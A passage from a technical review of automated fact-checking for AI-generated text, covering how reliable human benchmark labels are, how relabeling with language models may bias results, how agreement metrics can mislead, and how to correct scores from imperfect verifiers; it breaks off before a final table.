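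After obtaining a causal claim, a checker also has to judge it correctly. Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy (2025) argue in *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* that automated fact-checkers lack methods designed for this. Their system extracts the relations between events from the claim and the evidence, matches similar events and applies rules to find conflicts. They present their results on two fact-checking datasets as a first baseline.

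Misleading omission is harder to define, because every summary leaves things out and a text can be factually consistent without being complete. Dejl and colleagues test whether a checker notices when an answer presents only one side of a question on which the documents conflict. The VITAL study shows that removing the key fact leaves precision almost unchanged. Neither study measured whether readers came away with a false belief, so the claim that such omissions mislead people is supported only by argument.

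Misattribution means assigning a statement or opinion to the wrong person, or presenting someone's opinion as fact. A checker can catch the wrong name if the claim still includes the speaker. TriQua, which scores qualifiers separately, prompts the model to treat the existence of an opinion as the fact to check. It reduces a sentence saying that critics found a film thrilling to the claim that critics "expressed a positive view". This keeps the critics in the claim but weakens what they said, so a text that exaggerates lukewarm praise could pass. Liu and colleagues tested TriQua's overall scores, not this rule on its own, so the rule's effect on misattribution is unmeasured.

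## How far the human labels can be trusted

Researchers validate a checker by comparing its verdicts with human labels. When a label is wrong, the checker loses credit for a correct verdict or gains it for an incorrect one. Since 2024, several groups have rechecked widely used datasets and found many wrong labels, along with many texts on which careful readers disagree.

### How people label texts

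Annotators may judge a whole summary, each sentence, individual words or atomic facts. Judging a whole summary takes the least work, but the annotator has to find every error without guidance, and the label doesn't show which parts they checked. Judging smaller units takes more work but shows where annotators disagree.

Benchmarks usually reduce these judgments to one yes-or-no label per text. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, compiled the rules behind many datasets, including these:

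| Dataset | What annotators judged | When the text counts as consistent |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Whole summary, on a scale of 1 to 5 | Every expert gives it a 5 |
| QAGS summaries | Each sentence | A majority accepts every sentence |
| FRANK | Each sentence, with error types | A majority of annotators find no error |
| CLIFF | Individual words | No word is marked as an error |
| HaluEval | Nothing | The summary is the published reference, not a version that ChatGPT falsified |

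If only one of three annotators notices an error, the summary counts as inconsistent under SummEval's rule but consistent under FRANK's.

Annotators are either crowd workers, whom researchers hire online for short tasks, or experts. In this field, "expert" often means the researchers who wrote the paper.

### What agreement statistics measure

Two annotators can agree often simply because most texts are consistent. If each calls 90 percent of summaries consistent at random, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent. Cohen's kappa (for two annotators) and Fleiss' kappa (for more) correct for this:

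$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

P_o is the observed share of agreement and P_e is the share expected by chance. If these two annotators agree on 85 percent of summaries, kappa is only 0.17. If each had called half of the summaries consistent, the same 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can treat a 4 and a 5 as closer than a 1 and a 5, so it suits rating scales. The alphas of 0.51 and 0.34 for the QAGS summaries mean that annotators disagreed roughly half and two thirds as much, respectively, as they would have by chance.

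### Why agreement does not make a label correct

Annotators who overlook the same error agree with each other, so many labels can be wrong even when agreement is high. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) sampled 160 texts from each of four datasets in *TRUE* and had four language models judge them. When the models' combined verdict differed from the original label, two of the researchers relabeled the text without seeing the verdict or the label.

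| Dataset | Type of text | Agreement reported by its creators | Labels found to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | News summaries | Fleiss' kappa 0.70 | 16.9% |
| BEGIN | Chatbot replies | Krippendorff's alpha 0.70 | 21.2% |
| VitaminC | Claims with evidence | Fleiss' kappa 0.71 | 8.1% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 94.7% (not corrected for chance) | 6.2% |

In one BEGIN example, the source calls Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but annotators labeled the reply "She is the nominee in 2016" inconsistent. The samples are small, and the lower ends of the 95 percent confidence intervals range from 3.0 percent for PAWS to 15.8 percent for BEGIN.

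*STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) shows that annotators can agree and still miss errors. Three people judged every sentence in 96 machine-written summaries of short stories, with a kappa of 0.85, but other ways of labeling the same summaries found more real errors. For example, the three annotators missed an error in the summary of a story whose narrator courts a woman in order to kill her and eat her heart. The summary says he dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day.

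The choice of annotators matters even more. Subbiah and colleagues had four workers from each of two platforms label whole summaries, and counted a summary as consistent if at least three of the four accepted it. By this rule, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk accepted 97 percent of the summaries, and workers on Upwork, a site for hiring freelancers, accepted 64 percent. When the researchers did the task themselves, they accepted 45 percent. They also found it difficult. Before discussing their labels, all three agreed on only 46 percent of the summaries.

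Crowd workers can also mark errors that aren't there. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood paid 124 people to mark unsupported words in short hotel summaries. Only 24 percent passed both attention checks, despite three pilot studies and a bonus for passing. Specialists then reviewed 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32. The researchers suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a detail in a long description marked it as wrong. When two groups of workers marked the same summaries, the overlap between their marks had an F1 of about 0.3.

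### Whether annotators apply the strict rule

Zhang and colleagues suspected that annotators accept a summary when most of it is right instead of applying the strict rule, a tendency they call averaging bias. The benchmarks they studied have no human labels for individual sentences, so they had five open models judge the sentences. For each summary, they took the mean of the verdicts and the minimum, which applies the strict rule, and measured how strongly each correlated with the summary's human label.

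If annotators follow the strict rule and the judge is perfect, the minimum is identical to the human label and the correlation is 1. The mean correlates less strongly. For summaries of M sentences, each supported with probability p, the square of its correlation with the label is

$$\rho^2 = \frac{M\,p^{M-1}}{1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^{M-1}}$$

With three sentences and p = 0.9, the correlation is 0.95, so the minimum has only a small advantage. The judge's mistakes can erase that advantage, because one false alarm changes the minimum from 1 to 0 but lowers the mean of three verdicts by only a third. By the paper's formulas, a judge that is wrong about 10 percent of sentences would give both measures a correlation of about 0.59 in this example, even if every annotator applied the strict rule.

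The inference is therefore valid only if the judge's error rate per sentence is below the rate at which the two correlations would be equal for strict annotators. If the judge is below this threshold and the mean still correlates at least as well as the minimum, the annotators cannot all have been strict. The threshold is 0.175 for AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, and 0.322 for AggreFact-Other, mostly answers to questions and text written from retrieved documents. For HaluEval and for DiverSumm, a set of longer summaries, the calculation gives no threshold below 0.5, so the inference is valid for any judge better than guessing.

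The table gives the correlation with the benchmark label, with the minimum first and the mean second.

| Judge | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.47 |
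| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.26 |

The mean did better than the minimum for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on the other two benchmarks. For Qwen3-8B on AggreFact-CNN, the minimum was ahead only in the third decimal place. Zhang and colleagues also ran a simulation to show that a small gap does not prove the labels are free of the bias. In the simulation, the mean led by only 0.03 on AggreFact-CNN even when annotators averaged on 60 percent of the summaries.

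These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. HaluEval has the clearest gaps, but no annotator produced its labels. The mean probably does better there because HaluEval treats the published reference summaries as consistent, even though some contain unsupported fragments such as links to other articles.

In AggreFact-Other, the program that split the texts into sentences often produced fragments, and the reviewer could not judge 54 percent of the units in a sample. For two of the five judges, the maximum of the verdicts correlated better with the labels than the mean did. The maximum accepts a text if any sentence in it is supported, a rule no annotator would follow. Faulty splitting or false alarms by the judges could explain why it correlated better.

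It is also uncertain whether the judges were accurate enough. To estimate their error rates, an annotator labeled every sentence in 25 summaries from each benchmark. All the estimates were below the thresholds, but the samples were small. According to the paper's main text, the 95 percent confidence intervals were also below the thresholds, but its appendix shows intervals that cross them for all five judges on AggreFact-CNN and three on AggreFact-Other. On AggreFact-CNN, the estimates ranged from 0.12 to 0.16, with upper limits of 0.22 to 0.26. The thresholds depend on p, which comes from the same 25 summaries, and on the assumptions that errors are independent and that judges make mistakes equally often on supported and unsupported sentences.

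The manual review of suspicious summaries is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues called a summary suspicious if its label was "consistent" but all five judges rejected at least one sentence. An annotator checked the rejected sentences in up to 25 such summaries per benchmark.

| Benchmark | "Consistent" summaries that were suspicious | Rejected sentences confirmed as errors |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
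| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

One confirmed error involved a soccer summary that credited Leicester City with back-to-back wins over Arsenal and West Brom, when the source supported only the win over West Brom. Some labels are clearly wrong, but the review found few of them on AggreFact-CNN. It would have missed any wrong label that even one judge accepted.

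The confirmed errors do not show why annotators accepted these summaries. An annotator who misses half of all errors will reject summaries with many errors more often than summaries with one, so their labels will resemble an average even if they intend to be strict. Missed errors are the more likely explanation for many AggreFact-CNN labels, because 550 of the dataset's 1,017 summaries come from CLIFF and FRANK, whose annotators marked words or sentences and never gave an overall verdict.

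Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern within single sentences. They split about 10,000 human-labeled sentences from two other datasets into roughly five claims each, and the mean correlated better with the human label in all ten comparisons. Reviewers checked 20 sentences that people had accepted but that contained a claim all five judges rejected. They confirmed nine errors, including a city resolution numbered 20-0386 instead of 21-0386. The paper gives no error rate for the judges on these smaller claims, so false alarms may explain part of the result.

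### ClearFacts and GrayFacts

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, separated wrong labels from debatable ones. They collected 1,749 statements with source documents from 14 datasets, after using a language model to remove statements too vague to check. They then looked for doubtful labels in three steps:

1. Four language models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every statement. For 40 percent of the statements, at least one model disagreed with the human label.
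2. GPT-4o-mini assessed the dissenting model's explanation for completeness, logic and soundness. The 344 statements whose explanations passed all three tests went to human reviewers.
3. Two of the researchers read each explanation and recorded whether it was correct and whether anything about the case was debatable. They rechecked many of the cases on which they differed.

The reviewers found that 117 labels were wrong (6.7 percent of all the statements), 159 cases were ambiguous (9.1 percent), and the model was wrong in the other 68. Seo and colleagues warn against applying these percentages to the original datasets, because they had filtered and rebalanced the data and did not inspect the other 1,405 statements. They made ClearFacts by correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous cases, which they put into GrayFacts with their original labels.

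The table gives macro-F1 scores for some of the verifiers tested without examples in the prompt. Parentheses show ranks among the nine verifiers compared.

| Verifier | Before cleaning | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 (2) |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 (1) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 (6) |
| R1-distilled Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 (7) |
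| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9) | 67.2 (9) | 13.5 (3) |

Cleaning the labels raised every score, but MiniCheck's rose least, and it fell from second place to fifth. The fall in rank reflects a small difference in scores, as MiniCheck is only 1.7 points behind third place on ClearFacts.

The scores on GrayFacts are far below chance. Seo and colleagues suggest that this is because datasets differ in how they label ambiguous cases, but the selection process is probably a larger cause. A statement could enter GrayFacts only if one of the four models had contradicted its original label, so any verifier that judges like those models will score badly. GrayFacts is useful as a collection of hard cases, but a high score on it doesn't indicate a better verifier.

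### The re-annotation of DeFacto

DeFacto is a dataset of news summaries with people's written explanations of why a summary was inconsistent. Peisakhovsky and colleagues turned these explanations into lists of single errors and noticed that many errors were missing. They had GPT-4o propose as many errors as it could, then accepted or rejected each one themselves. This raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131.

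Of 500 summaries labeled consistent, 128 contained errors. The researchers also discarded 181 summaries from the whole set because they couldn't decide whether a proposed error was real. The published totals imply that 88 of these had been labeled consistent. The remaining 284 of the 500, or 57 percent, kept their label after the review.

Only one person reviewed most of the summaries. On 150 summaries that two people reviewed, the reviewers agreed on 88 percent of GPT-4o's proposals, with a kappa of 0.73.

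The four language models from 2024 that Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested got these results on the corrected data when they reasoned step by step:

| Model | Share of known errors found | Share of reported errors that were real | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

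Asking each model to decide first whether the summary had any errors, and to list them only if it did, lowered the average share of errors found from 0.57 to 0.42. The most common false alarms came from models missing a simple deduction from the source or flagging something the summary had left out, although the prompt limited the check to what the summary contained.

GPT-4o found only half of the known errors and came well behind Claude, even though it might have had an advantage. It had proposed many of those errors, and it also judged whether each model's descriptions matched them, although its judgments agreed closely with human ones.

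### Human adjudication of model verdicts

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) first had two language models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, check the summaries. Each model gave a reason for its answer and quoted the first unsupported words it found. If both models agreed with the original label, the label stood. Otherwise, two of the researchers read the original label and both models' answers, then decided independently. They discussed any disagreement and, if it remained, took a majority vote that counted the original label, both models' answers and their own.

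They reviewed all 41 conflicts in the QAGS summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 100 of the 242 in SummEval. Before discussion, the two people agreed on 88 percent of the QAGS conflicts and 83 percent of the SummEval ones. The next table shows the models' accuracy against the original and revised labels. The revised SummEval figures are estimates that assume the other 142 conflicts would have turned out the same way.

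| Model | QAGS, original | QAGS, revised | SummEval, original | SummEval, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 86.0% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | 96.2% | 86.9% | 90.7% |

When both models disagreed with the original label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 71 percent of the QAGS cases and 87 percent of the SummEval cases. The paper's percentages imply that the adjudicators agreed far more often when both models reported an error that the original annotators had not (43 of 44 cases) than when both models found no error in a summary labeled inconsistent (27 of 40).

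The models may have been right about the errors. But the adjudicators could see each model's argument, used their own definitions of hallucination and had no previous experience with the subject. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that the models' arguments can influence such decisions.

### Whether correction with language models favors language models

All these corrections depend on language models to find doubtful labels, so they may make language models look better than they are.

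If people review only the labels that a model disputes, its measured accuracy can only rise or stay the same. Suppose a model agrees with 850 of 1,000 labels, and reviewers side with it on 75 of the other 150. Its measured accuracy rises from 85 to 92.5 percent. If 5 percent of the 850 shared labels are also wrong, its true accuracy is only about 88 percent, but the review misses those errors. Nahum and colleagues, Seo and colleagues, and Atasoy and colleagues all left the labels that the model agreed with in place.

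A fluent explanation can convince a reviewer of an error that doesn't exist. Subbiah and colleagues showed annotators possible errors that GPT-4 had suggested. In one case, GPT-4 flagged a summary's description of a character as the victim of a curse. The annotators accepted this as an error, although the story supports the description. Annotators with the suggestions still caught 76 percent of a set of hard errors, compared with 52 percent for the researchers working without them.

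Language models tend to make similar mistakes, so labels corrected with one model's help may favor others. Seo and colleagues excluded from their ranking the four models that had flagged labels, but kept o1 and smaller Llama models, which come from the same developers as excluded models. There is little sign that this gave o1 or the Llama models an advantage. o1 scored 12.7 points higher on ClearFacts than on the uncorrected data, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 11.2 points higher. Qwen2.5 32B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, from other developers, gained 12.3 and 11.8 points. This comparison cannot rule out that the corrected labels favor general language models as a group over specialized checkers such as MiniCheck.

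Nahum and colleagues used the strongest safeguard against persuasion by hiding both the original label and the models' verdict from their reviewers. Their figures imply that the reviewers agreed with the models in about 46 percent of the cases where the models contradicted the original label, a much lower rate than in the study by Atasoy and colleagues. Persuasion may not explain the difference, because the studies used different models and datasets. When the models were more than 95 percent confident, however, the reviewers agreed with them in over two thirds of these cases. Many of the label errors are therefore real, although the size of the resulting gains is uncertain.

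Correcting the labels changed the ranking of the nine models. GPT-4's AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.93, which moved it from third place to first. The AUC of GPT-4o, which had not helped to flag labels, rose from 0.81 to 0.91. DeBERTa-v3, a small model, fell from second place to eighth. It had been trained on other examples from the same datasets, with their original labels, and had probably learned some of the annotators' mistakes.

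The type of correction also depends on how researchers use the model. Peisakhovsky and colleagues told GPT-4o to look for as many errors as possible, and their review turned many "consistent" labels into "inconsistent" ones. The cleaning by Seo and colleagues had the opposite effect, turning an almost evenly balanced dataset into ClearFacts, which has 897 supported statements and 693 unsupported ones. Researchers would get a fairer estimate of label errors by relabeling a random sample of texts, including those on which the model and the original annotators agree, without showing reviewers either verdict.

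### Mistakes and reasonable disagreement

A wrong resolution number is a plain mistake, and anyone who compares the two texts will see it. Other labels depend on how much a reader may infer. Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous cases in GrayFacts by their main cause:

| Cause | Share | Example or description |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or indirect context | 37.7% | The statement gives a person's full name and the document gives only part of it |
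| Language | 29.6% | A term is vague or has several meanings |
| Background knowledge | 20.1% | The reader has to know that H₂O is water |
| Numbers | 10.1% | The document has 1000.3 and the statement has 1000 |
| Other | 2.5% | |

Peisakhovsky and colleagues discarded similar cases. In one, the summary called an accident "serious" when the article said only that the injured needed hospital treatment. In another, the summary said the astronaut Chris Hadfield had left the International Space Station, while the article said it was time for him to leave.

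Clearer instructions could settle some of these cases. Peisakhovsky and colleagues count it as an error when the generated text adds a first name that the source doesn't give, while Seo and colleagues list this as ambiguous. Either rule would work if annotators and checkers both followed it.

Discussion helps reviewers catch oversights. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, the two reviewers agreed on 75.7 percent of the disputed texts at first and on 93.2 percent after discussion. Most of the changed labels went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", because one reviewer had noticed an error that the other had missed. Some of the remaining disagreement is probably about what the source implies, and a majority vote would hide it.

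Schmidtová and colleagues kept such disagreement in the data by recording the share of annotators who saw an error instead of a single label. They did this for another set of 120 hotel summaries, each with about 20 usable judgments. A checker is then not penalized for being uncertain where annotators disagree, but few datasets have enough annotators per text for this.

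## How agreement with human labels is measured, and what the figures hide

A checker's reported agreement with human labels depends on the statistic used to measure it, even when every label is correct. Two checkers with the same benchmark score can flag different claims and give opposite impressions of the system they check.

### Four measures of agreement

| Measure | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
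|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Do texts that people rate higher also get higher scores from the checker? | Whether the scores are too high or too low overall |
| Balanced accuracy | With a fixed cutoff, how often is the checker right, counting supported and unsupported claims equally? | Which kind of mistake it makes, and how common unsupported claims are |
| AUC-ROC | How often does a random supported claim score above a random unsupported one? | Where to put the cutoff |
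| System ranking | Does the checker put systems in the same order as people do? | Mistakes on single texts, and the size of the gaps between systems |

A checker that scores every supported claim 0.9 and every unsupported claim 0.8 has an AUC of 100 percent and a correlation of 1 with the labels. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, however, it accepts every claim, so its balanced accuracy is 50 percent. A cutoff of 0.85 would raise its balanced accuracy to 100 percent.

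AUC requires a numerical score, which some commercial models don't provide. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) reports no AUC for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI's interface does not release the model's token probabilities. The paper also distinguishes two uses of AUC: testing whether a checker's score separates supported from unsupported claims, and testing whether its confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones. A developer who sends doubtful verdicts to a person needs a checker that does well on the second test, and the one in the paper did worse on it than on the first.

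### The benchmarks and their age

The SummaC benchmark of 2021 covered only news summaries and used balanced accuracy. TRUE (2022) added chatbot replies and paraphrases. It rejected correlation across systems as the wrong test and used AUC on individual texts instead. AggreFact (2023) pooled more sets of news summaries. LLM-AggreFact, released with MiniCheck in 2024, now has eleven datasets, and a checker's score is its average balanced accuracy over them. FaithBench (2024) collects summaries by ten newer models but includes only summaries on which popular checkers disagreed, so low scores on it partly result from this selection.

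LLM-AggreFact's texts are also old. Its two AggreFact sets contain summaries by BART, T5 and PEGASUS, small models from around 2020, according to *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025). The benchmark's newest texts come from models released in 2023, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2.

Older systems made many more errors than recent ones. In the data that Godbole and Jia used, annotators found an unsupported statement in 17.9 percent of BART's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and in 2.3 percent of GPT-4's. This difference affects how much a user can trust a checker's flags. Suppose a checker accepts 85 percent of supported claims and catches 91 percent of unsupported ones. Its balanced accuracy is 88 percent, whatever the share of unsupported claims. But if half of the claims are unsupported, about one flag in seven is a false alarm, and if only 2 percent are, about nine in ten are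 false alarms.

### The best results of late 2026

The next table gives balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact as of 15 November 2026, with three of the eleven datasets shown separately. The figures come from *GauntletScore*, by Hobbs and Hinson (2026), who founded the company that sells the top system.

| System | Average | AggreFact-CNN | WiCE | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5 | 76.5 | 81.9 | 60.0 |
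| nimble-v4-max | 79.5 | 67.6 | 87.1 | 60.4 |
| Clef | 79.0 | 67.3 | 85.8 | 59.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7 | 65.5 | 87.1 | 60.6 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7 | 67.2 | 83.9 | 59.9 |

GauntletScore combines the verdicts of three commercial models. The other four are decision models, a type introduced in 2026 that returns a choice and a probability instead of text.

The ranking at the top means very little, because GauntletScore leads nimble-v4-max by 0.06 points and the 95 percent confidence interval for its average is two points wide. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported claims, so catching one more of them raises a system's average by 0.08 points, more than the lead. Without that dataset, nimble-v4-max would be ahead by 0.8 points. RAGTruth supplies 16,371 of the 29,320 test claims but has the same weight in the average as AggreFact-CNN, which supplies 558.

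The best average has risen only two points since 2024, when it was about 77 percent, although language models have improved greatly. On ExpertQA, which consists of answers to experts' questions, the best systems still score about 60 percent. Wrong and debatable labels are probably part of the reason scores aren't higher. The labels are also public, so any of these models may have seen them in training.

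### Equal accuracy with different errors

Do Rosario and Atef, who work for the chatbot company CustomGPT.ai, gave the same 495 LLM-AggreFact claims to Jev and GPT-6 Astra. Balanced accuracy was 73.3 percent for Jev and 73.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra, well within the margin of error. But Jev accepted 46 of the 198 unsupported claims, while GPT-6 Astra accepted 28. GPT-6 Astra is therefore the better choice for keeping unsupported claims away from users, although it cost 187 times as much. The test probably understates what GPT-6 Astra can do, because the prompt told it to answer without written reasoning and it rarely reasoned internally at the setting used.

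The averaging method also affects the score. Jev's balanced accuracy rose from 73.3 to 79.3 percent when Do Rosario and Atef pooled all the claims instead of averaging over datasets, even though the verdicts were the same.

Godbole and Jia compared five older checkers on LLM-AggreFact's validation data, which they divided into 14 datasets. The two best were GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a larger version of MiniCheck, with average balanced accuracies of 76.2 and 77.4 percent. Godbole and Jia measured the overlap between these two checkers' flags by dividing the number of claims that both flagged by the number that at least one flagged. The overlap was below 50 percent on 5 of the 14 datasets and below 65 percent on 9. If two checkers flag equally many claims, an overlap of 50 percent means that each flags only two-thirds of the claims the other flags. A developer who studies flagged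 claims to learn what a model gets wrong could therefore reach different conclusions with each checker.

On ExpertQA, the two had nearly opposite error rates:

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 68% | 53% | 61% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 53% | 67% | 60% |

Each checker's true positive and true negative rates also varied between datasets, so rates measured on one kind of text are a poor guide to rates on another. For both checkers, the two rates differed by more than 20 points on half of the datasets.

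### The score an imperfect verifier gives

The two rates determine how far a system's score will be from the truth. Let p be the share of the system's claims that the source supports, s the verifier's true positive rate and t its true negative rate. The verifier accepts a share s of the supported claims, which adds ps to the score. It also wrongly accepts a share 1 − t of the unsupported claims, which adds (1 − p)(1 − t). The expected score is

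$$E[\text{score}] = ps + (1-p)(1-t)$$

The table uses s = 0.9 and t = 0.6.

| Claims truly supported | Expected score | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 10% |
| 95% | 87.5% | 11.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 16% |
| 50% | 65% | 25% |
| 20% | 50% | 34% |

When 80 percent of the claims are supported, the verifier's score is exactly right even though 16 percent of its verdicts are wrong, because it wrongly rejects as many claims as it wrongly accepts. FActScore's error of less than 2 percent also compares average scores rather than individual verdicts.

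Differences between systems also shrink, because the formula multiplies them by s + t − 1. A true gap of 30 points, between 80 and 50 percent, becomes 15. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the score is too high when p is below (1 − t)/(2 − s − t), which is 0.8 here, and too low when p is above it.

For accurate systems, false alarms can make up most of the measured error. Hobbs and Hinson cite a leaderboard by the company Vectara, which uses an automatic checker to estimate how often models hallucinate in summaries. In October 2026, the rates on it were 6.5 to 19.2 percent for the newest models from four leading developers and 5.6 percent for GPT-4.1, from April 2025. If the checker wrongly rejected 5 percent of good summaries, a model that never hallucinated would still have a rate of 5 percent. A newer model could have a higher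 rate than an older one just because its wording causes more false alarms.

### Misjudged error rates and rankings

Godbole and Jia found large errors of this kind. One of their datasets, TofuEval-MediaSum, contains summaries of broadcast interviews. GPT-4 Turbo and MiniCheck-RoBERTa, a small version of MiniCheck, had almost the same balanced accuracy on it, 68.5 and 68.8 percent. The table shows their estimates for one of the summarizers.

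| | Human labels | GPT-4 Turbo | MiniCheck-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that are unsupported | 19.2% | 6.3% | 31.4% |
| Summaries with an unsupported claim | 49.0% | 19.2% | 78.8% |

The errors were more than twice as large for whole summaries, because under the strict rule one wrong verdict can change a summary's result. The direction of the error depended on the dataset. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B estimated that 75 percent of the claims from one ExpertQA system were unsupported, while annotators found 22 percent. On REVEAL, a set of reasoning steps, it underestimated the error rate of all three systems by 9 to 11 points.

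Such errors can mislead people about whether a task has room for improvement. The best summarizer on TofuEval-MediaSum left 18.6 percent of its claims unsupported. The lowest error rate estimated with GPT-4 Turbo was 6.3 percent, which would suggest that the task was nearly solved, while the lowest estimated with MiniCheck-RoBERTa was 29.7 percent.

Godbole and Jia tested whether checkers rank systems the same way human labels do. They used eight datasets, each with texts from six systems, and tested whether the difference in error rates between each pair of systems was statistically significant. On average, GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the human labels on 26 percent of pairs and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on 20 percent. In these cases, the checker either found a significant difference where the labels showed none or missed one that the labels showed. When a checker and the labels both showed a significant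 difference, they agreed on which system had the higher error rate.

How well a checker compares systems depends on how much their error rates differ. On TofuEval-MediaSum, the six summarizers' true error rates were all within two points, yet GPT-4 Turbo reported significant differences for 5 of the 15 pairs. On a set of long answers, where true error rates ranged from 7 to 79 percent, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B was right about all 15 pairs. A high correlation across very different systems is therefore weak evidence that a checker can compare two similar ones.

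### Copied wording and divided documents

Godbole and Jia sorted claims by the share of their word pairs that also occur in the source. All the checkers tended to accept unsupported claims that copied much of the source's wording and to reject supported claims that paraphrased heavily. In the summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most overlap. When developers use these checkers to compare systems, a system that copies will look more accurate than one that puts the same facts in its own words.

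Dividing a long document into chunks can also make a checker reject supported claims. Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on whole documents and then on chunks of 500 tokens, accepting a claim if the model found that any chunk supported it. On WiCE's longer documents, chunking lowered the share of supported claims accepted from 84 to 63 percent, while the share of unsupported claims caught rose only from 87 to 91 percent.

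They also checked whether chunking had separated words that a claim drew from different parts of the document. When it had, more than 10 percent of verdicts changed from supported to unsupported on 8 of 11 datasets, and fewer than 5 percent changed the other way. Chunking therefore penalizes systems that combine facts from distant parts of a document, as a good summary often must.

### Correcting the score

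If s and t are known, solving the formula for p gives the true share:

$$p = \frac{\text{score} + t - 1}{s + t - 1}$$

With s = 0.9 and t = 0.6, a score of 0.65 gives 0.25/0.5 = 0.50, which is the correct value. In practice, s and t are estimated from a sample of human labels. If t were estimated as 0.7 instead of 0.6, the same score would give 0.58.

Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected score:

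$$\frac{1}{(s+t-1)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{(1-p)^2\, t(1-t)}{m_0} + \frac{p^2\, s(1-s)}{m_1}\right]$$

Here q is the uncorrected score and n is the number of claims the verifier judged. The human labels used to estimate t and s cover m₀ unsupported and m₁ supported claims. A weak verifier makes s + t − 1 small, so the correction magnifies any uncertainty in the estimates. When s and t are both about 60 percent, as on ExpertQA, a one-point error in the score becomes a five-point error after correction.

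The corrected score can also be less precise than the average of the human labels alone. Suppose s is 0.9, t is 0.8 and p is 0.8, and a developer has 2,000 verifier verdicts and human labels for 200 random claims. The corrected score has a margin of error of about 7 points, compared with 5.5 for the average of the 200 human labels.

Lee and colleagues work out when correction is the better use of a fixed number of labels. If the two rates are equal, both must exceed about 85 percent for correction to be better, even with unlimited verdicts. At 90 percent, correction is better only if the true share is between 17 and 83 percent, and many current systems fall outside that range. GauntletScore's average rates on LLM-AggreFact, 82 and 77 percent, are too low, though its rates on some of the datasets are high enough.

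The formula also assumes that s and t are the same for the labeled sample and the system being scored. Suppose two systems each have 80 percent of their claims supported, but the verifier accepts 90 percent of the first system's supported claims and only 80 percent of the second's, because the second paraphrases more. With t = 0.6, their scores are 80 and 72 percent. Correcting both with the first system's rates gives 80 and 64 percent, which widens the gap from 8 points to 16 when the true gap is zero.

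Real rates can differ by more than this. Godbole and Jia studied RAGTruth answers to search questions. Annotators found 3.6 percent of Llama 2 70B's claims unsupported, but Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B flagged 26.2 percent, so it must have flagged at least 23 percent of the supported claims. It flagged only 4.3 percent of GPT-4's claims.

Godbole and Jia tested the correction on RAGTruth by estimating the rates from one system's texts and applying them to the other five. They also tried two ways of choosing a new cutoff from the same texts. The table gives the average error in the estimated share of unsupported claims, in percentage points.

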